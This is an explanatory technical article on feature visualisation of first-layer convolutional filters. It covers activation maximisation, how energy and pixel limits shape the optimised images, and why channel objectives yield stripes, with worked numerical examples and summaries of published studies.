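# Feature visualisation of first-layer filters in convolutional networks

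## What does a first-layer filter compute, and what does it mean to visualise it?

Feature visualisation is a group of methods for studying an artificial neural network by making pictures of what its parts respond to. In the most common form, a program starts with an image of random noise and gradually changes it to make one part of the network respond more strongly. Researchers use the resulting image as a clue to what that part detects. They apply the method mostly to convolutional neural networks, which classify photographs by passing them through layers, each working on the output of the one before.

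Unlike later layers, the first layer works directly on pixels, so anyone can display its learned weights as small colour pictures without a search. Yet the image that feature visualisation produces for a first-layer filter can look quite different from the filter. Weights that show a single border between dark and light may yield parallel stripes or a flat colour, depending on how the search is set up. Explaining this difference starts with the layer's arithmetic.

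### Sliding, multiplying and summing

A filter is a small grid of learned weights, which many papers call a kernel. As Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, the filter slides across the image, and at each location the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then adds a bias, a single learned number that belongs to the filter, and passes the result through a non-linear function. In the networks discussed here that function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A filter for colour images has three layers of weights, for red, green and blue, and the sum runs over all of them. In symbols, the response at position m is

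r(m) = max(0, z(m)), with z(m) = b + Σ w(c, u) · x(c, s·m + u),

where x is the image, w the weights and b the bias. The sum runs over the colours c and the places u in the grid. The number s is the stride, the distance in pixels between one position of the filter and the next.

A one-dimensional filter with five weights is small enough to work through by hand, and it will serve as the running example:

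A = (−1, −1, 0, 1, 1).

Networks of this kind usually subtract an average from the image first, so a pixel value of zero means average brightness and −1 means darker than average. Suppose A slides one pixel at a time, with no bias, along a row of five dark pixels (−1) followed by five light ones (1). The weighted sums at the six positions are 0, 2, 4, 4, 2, 0, and they peak where the step from dark to light falls in the middle of the filter. A uniform row gives zero everywhere because the five weights add up to zero. A step from light to dark gives the same six numbers with minus signs, which the ReLU turns into zeros. A is therefore a dark-to-light edge detector. A bias of −3 would act as a threshold, and the ReLU's output for the dark-to-light row would then be 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0.

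In signal processing, a convolution reverses the kernel before sliding it, so the operation above is properly a cross-correlation. Dumoulin and Visin point out that the two are interchangeable when the network learns the kernel, because training can just as well arrive at the reversed weights. The convention still matters when displaying the weights, because under the signal-processing convention the same five numbers would detect the opposite step.

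### One filter, thousands of units

The layer applies a filter's weights unchanged at every position, producing a map of responses called a channel, or feature map. Each position in the map is a unit, and the patch of the image that can affect it is its receptive field. Units in the same channel differ only in where their receptive fields lie.

Much of the literature blurs these terms. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. The article *Feature Visualization* (2017) distinguishes units from channels in its notation, with one index for the channel and two for the position, but one of its captions uses "neuron" for something identified only by layer and channel. This matters little until someone has to choose what to maximise, because raising one unit's response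 and raising the average response of its channel (the channel objective) are different problems, even though the weights are the same.

The number of units in a channel depends on the image size i, the filter size k, the stride s and the padding p, which is the number of zeros that the layer adds at each border. Dumoulin and Visin give the count along one side as

o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, is the network that researchers at Google entered in the 2014 ImageNet image-classification contest. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), the paper that describes it, gives a 224-pixel input, 7×7 filters and a stride of 2. With three pixels of padding the formula yields 112 positions a side, which agrees with the paper's output size. So each first-layer channel has 12,544 units, all running on the same 147 weights and one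 bias.

A stride above 1 gives the same result as computing a sum at every position and keeping only some of the sums. A stride of 2 keeps only 0, 4 and 2 of filter A's six sums. Starting one pixel later would keep a different set.

The networks discussed most often in this literature have quite different first layers. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduces VGG and restates the dimensions of AlexNet, the network with which Krizhevsky and colleagues beat earlier image classifiers in 2012. The ResNet figures come from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). The last two columns follow from the filter size and stride.

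| Network | Filter size | Stride | Weights per filter | Overlap of neighbouring receptive fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11×11 | 4 | 363 | 7 of 11 columns |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 7×7 | 2 | 147 | 5 of 7 columns |
| ResNet | 7×7 | 2 | 147 | 5 of 7 columns |
| VGG | 3×3 | 1 | 27 | 2 of 3 columns |

Simonyan and Zisserman observe that a 3×3 filter is the smallest that can represent left and right, up and down, and centre. It can fit little more than an edge or a thin bar, whereas an 11×11 filter can fit several stripes.

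*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, the ResNet paper, places batch normalisation, a step that standardises each channel's responses, between the convolution and the ReLU. After training, this step only multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another. This preserves the pattern in the weights, but if the multiplier is negative, the unit responds most strongly to the photographic negative of the displayed filter.

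### Frequency, phase and the Gabor filter

It is easiest to discuss whether a filter suits edges or stripes in terms of gratings, which are images of parallel stripes that repeat at a fixed interval. Along a line across the stripes, a smooth grating has the value cos(2πfn + φ) at pixel n, where f is the spatial frequency in cycles per pixel and φ is the phase, which sets where the light and dark parts fall. Stripes that repeat every eight pixels have f = 1/8. The finest grating that a pixel grid can represent has f = 1/2, with pixels alternating between light and dark. Moving the eight-pixel grating by two pixels across its stripes changes its phase by a quarter of a cycle but not its frequency.

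A single unit's response depends strongly on the phase of a grating. If a grating with a period of four pixels is placed so that filter A's receptive field contains 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, the weighted sum is 2. If the grating is then shifted by one pixel, so that the field contains −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, the sum is 0.

The amplitude spectrum leaves phase out. For a filter with weights w(n) it is

|W(f)| = |Σ w(n) · exp(−2πi f n)|,

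where i is now the imaginary unit. The number has a concrete meaning: it is the largest weighted sum that a grating of frequency f, with values between −1 and 1, can produce when one is free to choose its phase. For filter A it is 0 at f = 0 (a uniform image), about 3.41 at a period of eight pixels, 2 at a period of four, and 0 for the alternating pattern. The mirror-image filter (1, 1, 0, −1, −1) has exactly the same amplitude spectrum, although it detects the opposite step. An amplitude spectrum, then, cannot show which side of an edge is dark. Nor can it show that there is an edge at all, because a sharp step is a mixture of many frequencies whose phases line up at one place, and the spectrum has discarded the lining-up.

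The usual model of an oriented first-layer filter is the Gabor filter, a grating that fades out away from its centre:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πf x′ + φ),

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ, y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

The angle θ turns the stripes, σ sets how quickly they fade, and γ sets how long they are compared with the width of the patch. The frequency f and phase φ are as before. If σ is small compared with the period 1/f, only one light-dark transition or one bar remains visible. If σ is large, the same formula gives several stripes.

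Phase decides which kind of pattern sits at the centre. Take one dimension, seven pixels, a period of six pixels and σ = 1.5. With φ = 0 the weights are roughly

(−0.14, −0.21, 0.40, 1, 0.40, −0.21, −0.14),

a light bar with dark flanks. This filter is even-symmetric: the weights at equal distances on either side of the centre are equal. With φ = −90° the weights become

(0, −0.36, −0.69, 0, 0.69, 0.36, 0),

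which is odd-symmetric, since the weights on the two sides have equal size and opposite sign. It is an edge detector, and filter A is a blunter version of it. A dark-to-light step centred on the filter, (−1, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 1), gives the odd filter a weighted sum of 2.1 and the even one nothing. A centred light bar three pixels wide on a dark ground does the reverse, with 2.5 for the even filter and 0 for the odd.

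An odd filter's weights cancel in pairs, so it does not respond to uniform brightness. An even filter's weights need not cancel, and those of the bar detector above add up to about 1.1, so it responds positively to an evenly lit patch. Trained filters are seldom purely odd or even, but any filter is the sum of an odd part and an even part.

### Activation maximisation

Neuroscientists looked for the preferred stimuli of single cells long before anyone did so for artificial networks. Nguyen and colleagues trace the idea to Hubel and Wiesel, who showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. With an artificial network, the experimenter can also calculate how changing any pixel would change the response, and use that to build the stimulus from scratch.

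Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) did this in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, and both Nguyen and colleagues and *Feature Visualization* credit them with the idea. They had considered simply collecting the real images to which a unit responds most. But then one must choose how many to keep and work out what they have in common, and it is hard to know which part of each image caused the response. Their alternative was an optimisation problem, which they named activation maximisation:

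maximise h(x) over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here h(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, and the network's weights stay fixed. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, so the constraint limits the image's total contrast. Without a limit, no best image exists, because doubling every pixel value in an image that excites filter A also doubles the weighted sum. Many later methods replace the fixed norm with a penalty. In the notation of Nguyen and colleagues, these methods maximise a(x) − R(x), where a is the activation and R grows as the image becomes less acceptable, for instance less smooth.

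Erhan and colleagues used "activation" to mean the summed input plus the bias, before the non-linear function. This choice is useful with a ReLU, whose output is flat at zero wherever the sum is negative. A search that starts there has no slope to follow in the output, but it does in the sum.

They used gradient ascent. They filled an image with random pixel values, computed the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the pixels, and moved the image a step along it. After each step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples, and stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. They ran this on units in the second and third layers of two kinds of network, trained on handwritten digits and on 12×12 patches of natural images. Most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. With 20×20 patches, the search no longer converged to a single pattern.

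These networks were fully connected, so every first-layer unit had its own weights for every pixel. A filter and a unit were therefore the same thing, and there was no choice between maximising a unit and maximising a channel. That choice arises in convolutional networks, which Erhan and colleagues left for future work.

### Why search for what one can already see?

A first-layer filter has one weight for each pixel and colour in its receptive field, so it is already a small picture. To display it, one rescales the weights so that zero becomes mid-grey, positive weights become lighter and negative ones darker in each colour. As early as 2009, Erhan and colleagues described this as the typical way of comparing first-layer features. They also remarked that the optimal image for a first-layer unit is "proportional to the filter itself". On that account, searching for the optimal image is unnecessary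 in the first layer, because it uses extra computation to find a picture that one could get by displaying the weights.

First-layer filters can be viewed directly, so searching for an optimised image is more useful in deeper layers. A filter in VGG's second convolutional layer has 3×3×64 weights, and its 64 planes correspond to the first layer's channels rather than to colours. One can still print them, but lecture slides from Georgia Tech's deep learning course, *CS 4803 / 7643*, call the result "not that interesting". Researchers therefore use optimised images for these layers, but they have no independent picture to compare them with. If such an image is full of stripes, the stripes might reflect what the network learned, or they might come from the choice of objective, the constraint on the image, or the search procedure.

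In the first layer, the weights are known exactly, so we can tell which parts of an optimised image come from the weights and which don't. This is the reason to run the optimisation there, even though we can see the filter without it. For example, the direct picture of filter A has two dark pixels, a grey one and two light ones. If an optimised image for A shows a third band, the weights alone did not produce it, and the calculation is short enough to trace its source.

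## Which image excites a single unit most?

A few lines of algebra give the image that most excites a first-layer unit, and the answer depends on how one limits the image. If the total energy of the patch (the sum of its squared pixel values) is capped, the best patch is a scaled copy of the filter. If each pixel must instead stay within a range, the best patch contains only the signs of the weights, which can turn a filter with a single visible bar into a picture of stripes. The worked numbers below are calculated from the definition of the weighted sum.

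### A limit on energy

Write w for the weights and x for the pixels in the receptive field, both as plain lists of numbers, so that the weighted sum is b + w·x. The bias b adds the same amount for every patch, so it cannot change which patch is best. Neither can the ReLU, as long as some permitted patch makes the sum positive. That leaves w·x, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it:

w·x ≤ ‖w‖ ‖x‖,

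with equality only when x is a positive multiple of w (or zero). If the energy is fixed at ρ², the best patch is therefore

x* = ρ w / ‖w‖, with response b + ρ‖w‖.

Any patch is the sum of a part proportional to the filter and a remainder whose products with the weights add up to zero. The remainder uses up energy but adds nothing to the unit's response, so the best patch has no remainder.

The squared weights of filter A add up to 4, so ‖A‖ = 2. Among patches with an energy of 4, (−1, −1, 0, 1, 1) produces the largest response, 4. The striped patch (1, −1, 0, 1, −1) has the same energy but produces a response of 0. Half a cycle of the broader eight-pixel grating, (−1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 1), produces a response of 3.94 when scaled to an energy of 4. Five pixels cover too little of this grating to distinguish it from an edge using one unit's response.

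Erhan and colleagues bounded the norm of the image, so this confirms their remark about first-layer units. Penalising the image's energy has the same effect. Maximising w·x − (λ/2)‖x‖² gives x = w/λ, which is again a copy of the filter, with λ setting its contrast.

### A limit on each pixel

If every pixel must lie between −1 and 1 and nothing limits the total energy, one can choose each pixel separately, because it contributes only its own weight times its own value. The response is largest when pixels with positive weights are 1 and pixels with negative weights are −1. Pixels with zero weight can take any allowed value. The largest response is the bias b plus the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

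For filter A this gives (−1, −1, any, 1, 1) and a response of 4, almost the same answer as before. The agreement is an accident of the example, because A's non-zero weights all have the same size. The light-bar filter (−0.14, −0.21, 0.40, 1, 0.40, −0.21, −0.14) separates the two limits. Its best patch is now

(−1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1),

with a response of 2.5, whereas a copy of the filter with its brightest pixel at 1 gives only 1.4. A copy with the same energy as the black-and-white patch would give 3.2, but its central pixel would have to be 2.2, well outside the range.

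The pixel limit therefore exaggerates faint weights. The effect grows if one extends the same Gabor formula from seven pixels to thirteen. The extra weights are tiny: −0.014 four pixels from the centre, then 0.002 and 0.0003. A picture of the weights still shows one light bar with dark flanks. But the best patch is

(1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1),

which is a full-contrast grating with a period of six pixels. Its two outermost light bands supply less than 0.2 per cent of the response. This is a maximisation of one unit at one position, so stripes in an optimised image need not come from the channel objective. In a trained filter, where the faint outer weights may be little more than noise, the same rule would produce full-contrast speckle.

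Colour behaves the same way. If red, green and blue each have their own range, every pixel with non-zero weights takes one of eight extreme colours: black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow. A filter with a soft transition from dull orange to dull blue can therefore produce a patch in saturated colours.

Erhan and colleagues tried limiting the pixel values of their digit images to between 0 and 1, but got worse results. They wanted a filter-like picture and saw no need for its values to lie in the same range as the input.

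### What the search does to the pixels

A program that runs gradient ascent does not use these formulas. It repeats the update that Nguyen and colleagues write as

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂a/∂x(t),

where ε is the step size. The gradient of a first-layer weighted sum is the filter itself, whatever the image, so after t steps the patch is x(0) + tεw. Activation maximisation is in general a non-convex problem, in which different starts can lead to different answers. A single first-layer unit is an exception. Every start heads in the same direction, and the original noise fades in comparison as the filter's pattern grows.

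Pixels outside the receptive field have no gradient. In a 224-pixel image, a 7×7 filter covers 49 of the 50,176 pixels, so the search changes about 0.1 per cent of the picture. The other pixels keep their starting values unless a penalty or a rescaling step shrinks them. The same holds for a pixel inside the field with zero weight, such as the middle pixel of A. Random shifts of the image during the search spread the pattern further, because they move the receptive field.

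A search that maximises the ReLU's output, rather than the sum before it, often cannot start. If filter A has a bias of −3, the output is zero until the weighted sum of the pixels exceeds 3. When the five starting pixels are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the sum exceeds 3 in only one start in 384. The other 383 searches never move, because small changes to the pixels leave the output at zero, even though the best patch gives a response of 1.

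Colour normalisation affects the colours of the optimised image. It subtracts an average from each colour value and usually divides the result by that colour's spread over the training images. Suppose a filter weights red and green equally, but red values vary twice as much as green ones. The displayed patch then has twice as much red contrast as green if the limit applies to the energy of the normalised input, but half as much if it applies to the stored pixel values instead. The unit is the same in both cases, so the tint of an optimised image is weak evidence about a filter's colour preference unless one knows where the limit applied.

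### One unit in ResNet34

Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, ran the single-unit search on ResNet34, a 34-layer network they trained on ImageNet. They maximised the unit at the centre of a feature map. The earliest layer they tried was the first max-pooling layer, where each unit outputs the largest of nine neighbouring first-layer responses. Those responses come from a 3×3 block of 7×7 fields spaced two pixels apart, so the unit's receptive field was 11×11 pixels. The search started from an image of zeros and ran for 31 steps of the Adam optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay (a penalty on large pixel values) of 10⁻⁶.

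For comparison, they averaged the ImageNet validation patches that produced a positive response in the same unit. They compared the optimised images with these averages by eye and judged them similar, giving channel 18 at three depths of the network as an example. They also optimised images for whole channels, and those images varied with the experimental conditions.

With these settings, Adam divides each pixel's step by a running estimate of the size of that pixel's gradient. The gradient is constant here, so the division cancels the size of the weight and leaves its sign. Every pixel with a non-negligible weight moves by 0.1 at each step and ends near 3.1 or −3.1 after 31 steps. The weight decay is far too small to interfere, since as the only constraint it would let the pixels grow to a million times the weights. By this calculation, the search should produce the same sign pattern as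 a pixel limit, even though it imposes no such limit. Plain gradient ascent from the same starting image would have produced a copy of the filter. Comparing the positions of the light and dark areas by eye would hardly reveal the difference.

Starting the search from zero also matters, because a blank image gives each first-layer unit only its constant term, and the search can begin only if that constant is positive. Kobayashi and Shouno found 13 channels in the first max-pooling layer that gave no output for any validation image. In such channels, a search from zero would probably never move. These silent channels still mattered to the network, since adding random positive noise to all 13 raised the classification loss by about 1.27. In an otherwise similar network without ResNet's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past later layers, only two channels were silent, and adding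 noise to them made no measurable difference. Kobayashi and Shouno suspected that the skip connections let later layers use the silent channels for other features.

### Averages of natural patches

In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) mainly used a more selective average. For each unit of VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers, they took up to 100 image patches that produced at least 70 per cent of the unit's highest activation. They then averaged the patches, weighting each by its activation relative to that maximum. In the first layer, with its 7×7 fields, the averages showed oriented edges of different frequencies and colours. Some averages in every layer were blurred, which they attributed to variety among the patches.

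Averaging real patches avoids the arbitrary choices of an optimiser but brings in the statistics of photographs. Suppose patches are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix C, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. The average of the patches that excite a unit with filter w is then proportional to Cw, whether it weights all positive responses equally or favours the strongest. If pixels varied independently and equally, Cw would be a copy of the filter. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so multiplying by C blurs the filter.

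Take a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 at a distance of two pixels, and so on. The average for filter A is then proportional to

(−1, −0.70, 0, 0.70, 1),

a gradual ramp where the filter has a step. The light-bar filter fares worse. Its average is proportional to

(0.79, 0.91, 1.08, 1.18, 1.08, 0.91, 0.79),

and the dark flanks have vanished. Real patches do not follow a normal distribution, so these figures are only a guide, but they show the direction of the error. Averaging tends to wash out faint side bands, while the pixel limit draws them at full strength. Two visualisations of one unit can therefore disagree about the number of stripes even when both procedures work exactly as intended. The agreement that Kobayashi and Shouno saw is reassuring about the position and orientation of the pattern, and says little about how many bands it has.

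### Exciting a unit more than its neighbours

The patch that excites a unit most may excite another unit even more. Nguyen and colleagues describe this for output units, where an image made for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the unit for the similar-looking impala as well. It also happens in the first layer. If B = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2), then A's best patch, (−1, −1, 0, 1, 1), gives A a response of 4 and B a response of 6.

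One remedy they discuss is to maximise the softmax, which divides the exponential of one unit's activation by the sum of the exponentials over the layer. With only A and B in the layer and no biases, this amounts to maximising (A − B)·x, so under an energy limit the best patch is proportional to (1, 0, 0, 0, −1). This patch is light on the left and dark on the right, the opposite of what A detects. The softmax still favours A because A's weighted sum is −2 and B's is −4. A selective image like this shows how the two filters differ, but it can be a poor guide to what either one detects.

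### Predicting the other responses

People hope to learn from a maximising image how the unit will respond to other images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examine this mathematically, using images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. They give an observer the image that maximises a function, the image that minimises it, and the function's values at both. They then ask whether the observer can predict the function's value on a new image, exactly or approximately, or at least tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

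Always guessing the midpoint of a function's range gives an error of at most half that range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of reading the images can guarantee a smaller error for unrestricted functions, neural networks, piecewise affine functions (flat pieces joined together) or monotonic functions. For any function in these classes, there is another with the same two images and the same two values on which the method fails. For convex functions, the unavoidable error falls to a quarter of the range. Of the classes they examine, only constant functions and affine functions of a single input pass all three tests. Knowing a limit on how fast a function can change helps with the easiest question if that limit is small enough.

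A first-layer unit is affine before the ReLU, which might suggest that it passes. But it has 27 inputs in VGG and 147 in GoogLeNet, and affine functions with more than one input fail. The pixel limit explains why, since it reveals the signs of the weights and hides their relative sizes. Consider two filters without bias:

O = (−1.9, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 1.9) and I = (−0.1, −1.9, 0, 1.9, 0.1).

With pixels between −1 and 1, O and I have the same best patch as A, with a response of 4, and the same worst patch, with a response of −4. The three visualisations are therefore identical, but on the striped patch (1, −1, 0, 1, −1), O gives −3.6, I gives 3.6 and A gives 0.

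An energy limit removes the difficulty. In an appendix, Geirhos and colleagues note that for affine functions the negative result relies on the bounded pixels, and that without those bounds the best image is proportional to the weights. With a cap on energy instead, the observer can recover everything:

w = x* (f_max − f_min) / (2ρ²), and b = (f_max + f_min) / 2.

For A, with ρ = 2 and maximum and minimum values of 4 and −4, the first formula returns A. After the ReLU, the minimum is usually zero, so part of this information is lost. For example, a unit with filter A and a bias of −3 has the same best patch at that energy as a unit with filter A/4 and no bias, and both reach a maximum of 1. If the contrast of the patch is halved, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.5. The picture still shows the right pattern, but not how much contrast the unit needs.

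These worst-case theorems establish that a misleading twin exists for a given function, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Borowski and colleagues (2021), in which participants saw maximising and minimising images for a unit and had to pick which of two photographs activated it more. People did better than chance, though each pair contained one photograph with extremely high activation and one with extremely low. The theorems allow such success on particular units and only rule out a guarantee of it. In the first layer, the weights are enough to tell O from I.

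In deeper layers, a unit's optimised image can be deliberately made to misrepresent its behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues built a "fooling circuit" of six units, one of which classifies the input as a photograph or a synthetic visualisation. The circuit's output unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its optimised image shows a doughnut. Fitting such circuits throughout the last layer of InceptionV1 lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a second method, they gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same optimised image without changing the network's accuracy. Natural examples are not guaranteed to be reliable either. Geirhos and colleagues cite work by Nanfack and colleagues (2024) on manipulating which real images activate a unit most.

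Geirhos and colleagues built one version of the circuit so that a unit's optimised image showed the *Mona Lisa*. They added a convolutional filter 224 pixels wide and copied the painting's pixel values into its weights. Because this filter is applied directly to the input pixels, the search recovered the pattern in its weights. Anyone who displayed those weights would see the painting without running a search.

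## Why does maximising a whole channel produce stripes?

A single edge excites only the few units near it, while a field of stripes has an edge every few pixels. A search that maximises a whole channel therefore tends to fill the image with stripes, even when the filter's weights show one edge. This happens when the search squares the responses or passes them through the ReLU before adding them up. If it adds the plain weighted sums instead, positive and negative responses cancel, and the result is a flat colour or no change.

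The calculations below follow from the definition of the weighted sum and assume that the filter moves one pixel at a time. Those that compare whole rows of pixels also assume that the right end of each row joins the left, so that the borders don't affect the totals.

### The channel and DeepDream objectives

*Feature Visualization* defines its objectives in index notation, with n for the layer, x and y for the position and z for the channel. A colon stands for every value of an index:

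- single position: layer_n[x, y, z]
- channel: layer_n[:, :, z]
- DeepDream: layer_n[:, :, :]²

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of the images in "Feature Visualization" with the channel objective. They recommend the DeepDream objective for studying a layer as a whole. It is named after a 2015 Google technique that fills photographs with dreamlike detail.

The notation doesn't specify how to combine activations from different positions, or whether to do so before or after the ReLU. Documentation and code are more specific. *Native Objectives*, a manual page for the feature-visualisation library Lucent, defines the channel objective as the mean activation over all positions and makes it the default. Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, gives DeepDream's objective as the squared activation of all the neurons in a layer. The code in Keras' *Deep Dream* also sums the squared activations,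 then divides by their number, which doesn't change the image that maximises the objective.

Papers use the names inconsistently. *DeepDream at the Neuron Level* (Fu, 2023) describes DeepDream as increasing the response of one channel, which is the channel objective in the notation above.

Feature visualisation code often reads a layer's values before its ReLU. For a deep layer, the ReLUs of all the earlier layers are still between the image and the objective. A first-layer channel has no earlier ReLUs, so if it is read before its own ReLU, there is only multiplication and addition between the image and the objective.

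### Averaging before the ReLU

If M is the number of positions, the plain average of the weighted sums is

J = b + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_u w(u) · x(m + u).

An interior pixel appears in this sum once for every weight, because each weight passes over it as the filter slides along. Its gradient is therefore

∂J/∂x(n) = (1/M) Σ_u w(u),

the sum of the weights divided by M. This is the same for every interior pixel, whatever the image looks like. The search can only make the interior uniformly lighter or darker, and all information about the arrangement of the weights has dropped out.

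The weights of filter A = (−1, −1, 0, 1, 1) add up to zero, so the search never changes the interior, and any noise it started from stays there. With the light-bar filter from the earlier examples, whose weights add up to 1.1, the whole interior becomes lighter.

The borders behave differently because some weights never reach the outermost pixels. Suppose the layer adds two zeros at each end, so that A gives one response per pixel. Multiplied by M, the gradient along the row is then

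(−2, −1, 0, 0, …, 0, 0, 1, 2).

The two pixels at the left border darken, the two at the right border brighten, and the interior does not change. The image therefore has a dark line on the left and a light line on the right, which show almost nothing about A.

In a colour filter, each colour has its own sum of weights. If these sums are 2 for red, −1 for green and 0.5 for blue, an energy limit gives a uniform field with red, green and blue in those proportions. A limit on each pixel value gives magenta, because red and blue rise to their maximum and green falls to its minimum. Trained weights seldom add to exactly zero, so under a pixel limit even a tiny sum produces a saturated colour if the search runs long enough.

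Lucent attributes the repetition in channel images to translation equivariance, but this is only part of the explanation. Equivariance means that moving a pattern in the image moves the channel's response by a corresponding amount. The same feature should therefore excite the channel wherever it appears, and averaging over positions should repeat it across the image. The plain average has the same equivariance, yet it produces a uniform field because it places a copy of the filter at every position and the copies overlap and blend. Repetition also needs something that makes the search favour some positions over others.

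### Adding up squares

Squaring prevents the cancellation, because strongly negative responses then count as much as strongly positive ones. Leave out the bias for the moment and consider

J = Σ_m z(m)².

Any row of pixels is a sum of gratings, one for each spatial frequency. A filter changes the amplitude and phase of each grating but not its frequency, and the factor by which it multiplies the amplitude is the amplitude spectrum |W(f)|. Parseval's theorem says that the energy of a signal equals the combined energy of its gratings. Applied to the responses, it gives

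J = Σ_f |W(f)|² · E(f),

where E(f) is the energy that the image has at frequency f.

For a fixed total energy, the objective is highest when all the energy is where |W(f)| is largest. For example, with filter A, the objective per unit of energy is 11.7 for a grating with a period of eight pixels and 4 for one with a period of four. It is 7.8 for an image that divides its energy equally between them.

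For filter A, with θ = 2πf, the spectrum is

|W| = 2 |sin θ + sin 2θ|.

A's response peaks at θ ≈ 53.6°, where cos θ + 2 cos 2θ = 0. The peak value is about 3.52. The image that maximises the channel is therefore a smooth grating that repeats about every 6.7 pixels, although A is only five pixels wide and contains one edge.

The formula for J contains no phase, so sliding the stripes sideways does not change J. This is the main difference from the single-position objective. The single-position search lines up the gratings that make up an edge at the unit's position, because they must line up there to excite the unit. When the objective sums over all positions, lining up at any particular place does not increase J, so combining several frequencies has no advantage.

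On a ring of 64 pixels, only gratings with a whole number of cycles fit. The grating with ten cycles, a period of 6.4 pixels, gives the highest total, about 789 if the image's energy is 64. A row that is half dark and half light has the same energy but gives a total of only 80, and half of that comes from the light-to-dark step, where A's response is negative.

Gradient ascent approaches the grating gradually. With a step size of ε, each step increases the amplitude of a grating of frequency f by 2ε|W(f)|² times its present value, so the frequencies near the peak grow fastest. The starting noise determines the phase, so a different random start shifts the stripes. The last stage is slow because frequencies close to the peak grow at almost the same rate. On the 64-pixel ring, the rates for nine and ten cycles differ by only 0.2 per cent. A search that stops early will leave a mixture of similar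 gratings, with stripes that vary in spacing and fade in places.

### Random filters also give gratings

Saxe, Koh and colleagues proved the result for two-dimensional images in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011). They wanted to know why some networks with random, untrained filters classify images well. They cite Jarrett and colleagues (2009), who reached 53 per cent accuracy on a standard set of object photographs with random filters and 54.2 per cent with trained ones. Jarrett and colleagues had also used gradient ascent to search for the best input to each unit, and often found sinusoidal patterns that could shift without affecting the response.

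Saxe and colleagues analysed square pooling, in which a pooling unit adds up the squared responses of one filter over a window of n×n pixels. If the window covers the whole image, this is the sum of squares above. They first let the filter wrap around the edges of the window. Among inputs with an energy of one, a best input is then

x(m, s) = (√2/n) · cos(2πmv/n + 2πsh/n + φ),

where m and s are the pixel's coordinates, and v and h are the numbers of cycles along the two sides of the window. The pair (v, h) is the one at which the filter's amplitude spectrum is largest, and the phase φ is free. If the spectrum is largest at zero frequency, the best input is a uniform field.

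The proof uses the same reasoning as the one-dimensional case. A Fourier transform diagonalises the matrix that represents the sliding filter, so each frequency contributes separately and the one with the largest contribution gives the maximum. Saxe and colleagues also covered ties in an earlier version of the paper. If several frequencies share the highest amplitude, any mixture of them is equally good. But if the weights are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, there is a single peak with probability one.

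The proof does not require the filter to look striped. For example, the weights (1, −2, 1, 2, −1) have no obvious pattern, but their spectrum peaks at about 5.29 for a period of exactly three pixels, so maximising the squares gives a regular grating with that period. Saxe and colleagues showed the same thing by computing the best 20×20 inputs for six random 6×6 filters. Clean stripes in such an image are therefore no evidence that training produced a filter tuned to stripes.

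Networks normally apply the filter only where it fits inside the image, without wrapping. For that case they proved that some grating comes close to the best possible response. For inputs with an energy of one, the shortfall is at most

4k³‖w‖² / n,

where k is the width of the filter. The bound is loose for small windows. No response can exceed k²‖w‖², so the guarantee says nothing until n is more than four times k. With k = 6 and n = 20, as in their examples, it allows a shortfall of 43‖w‖² when the response cannot exceed 36‖w‖². For a 7×7 filter on a 224-pixel image, the shortfall is at most 6.1‖w‖² and the ceiling is 49‖w‖², so the guarantee is useful for a filter with a high peak.

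The reasoning also depends on every position using the same weights. To check whether this matters for classification, Saxe and colleagues compared 11 random-weight architectures with versions that had a different random filter at each location. The networks with shared filters were more accurate, on average by 3.8 percentage points on one set of images and 1.5 on another. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that the preference for gratings caused the improvement, because sharing weights also changes other things about a network.

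The theorem applies only when the search squares the filter's outputs without a ReLU. If the search squares the ReLU's outputs instead, only the positive half of each cycle counts. For filter A, adding a faint grating with half the period then sharpens the positive peaks and raises the total by about one per cent. The best image is no longer a perfect sinusoid, though the difference would be hard to see. The full DeepDream objective also adds up all the channels of a layer, so in the first layer it selects the frequency and colours that produce the strongest total response from the filters.

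### Averaging after the ReLU

The channel objective in common use takes the average of the activations,

J = (1/M) Σ_m max(0, z(m)).

Units with negative sums contribute no gradient, so the gradient for the image is found by adding one copy of the filter at each active position and dividing by M. With an energy limit, the best image is proportional to this total. With a pixel limit, each pixel of the best image is at its positive or negative limit, matching the sign of the total at that pixel.

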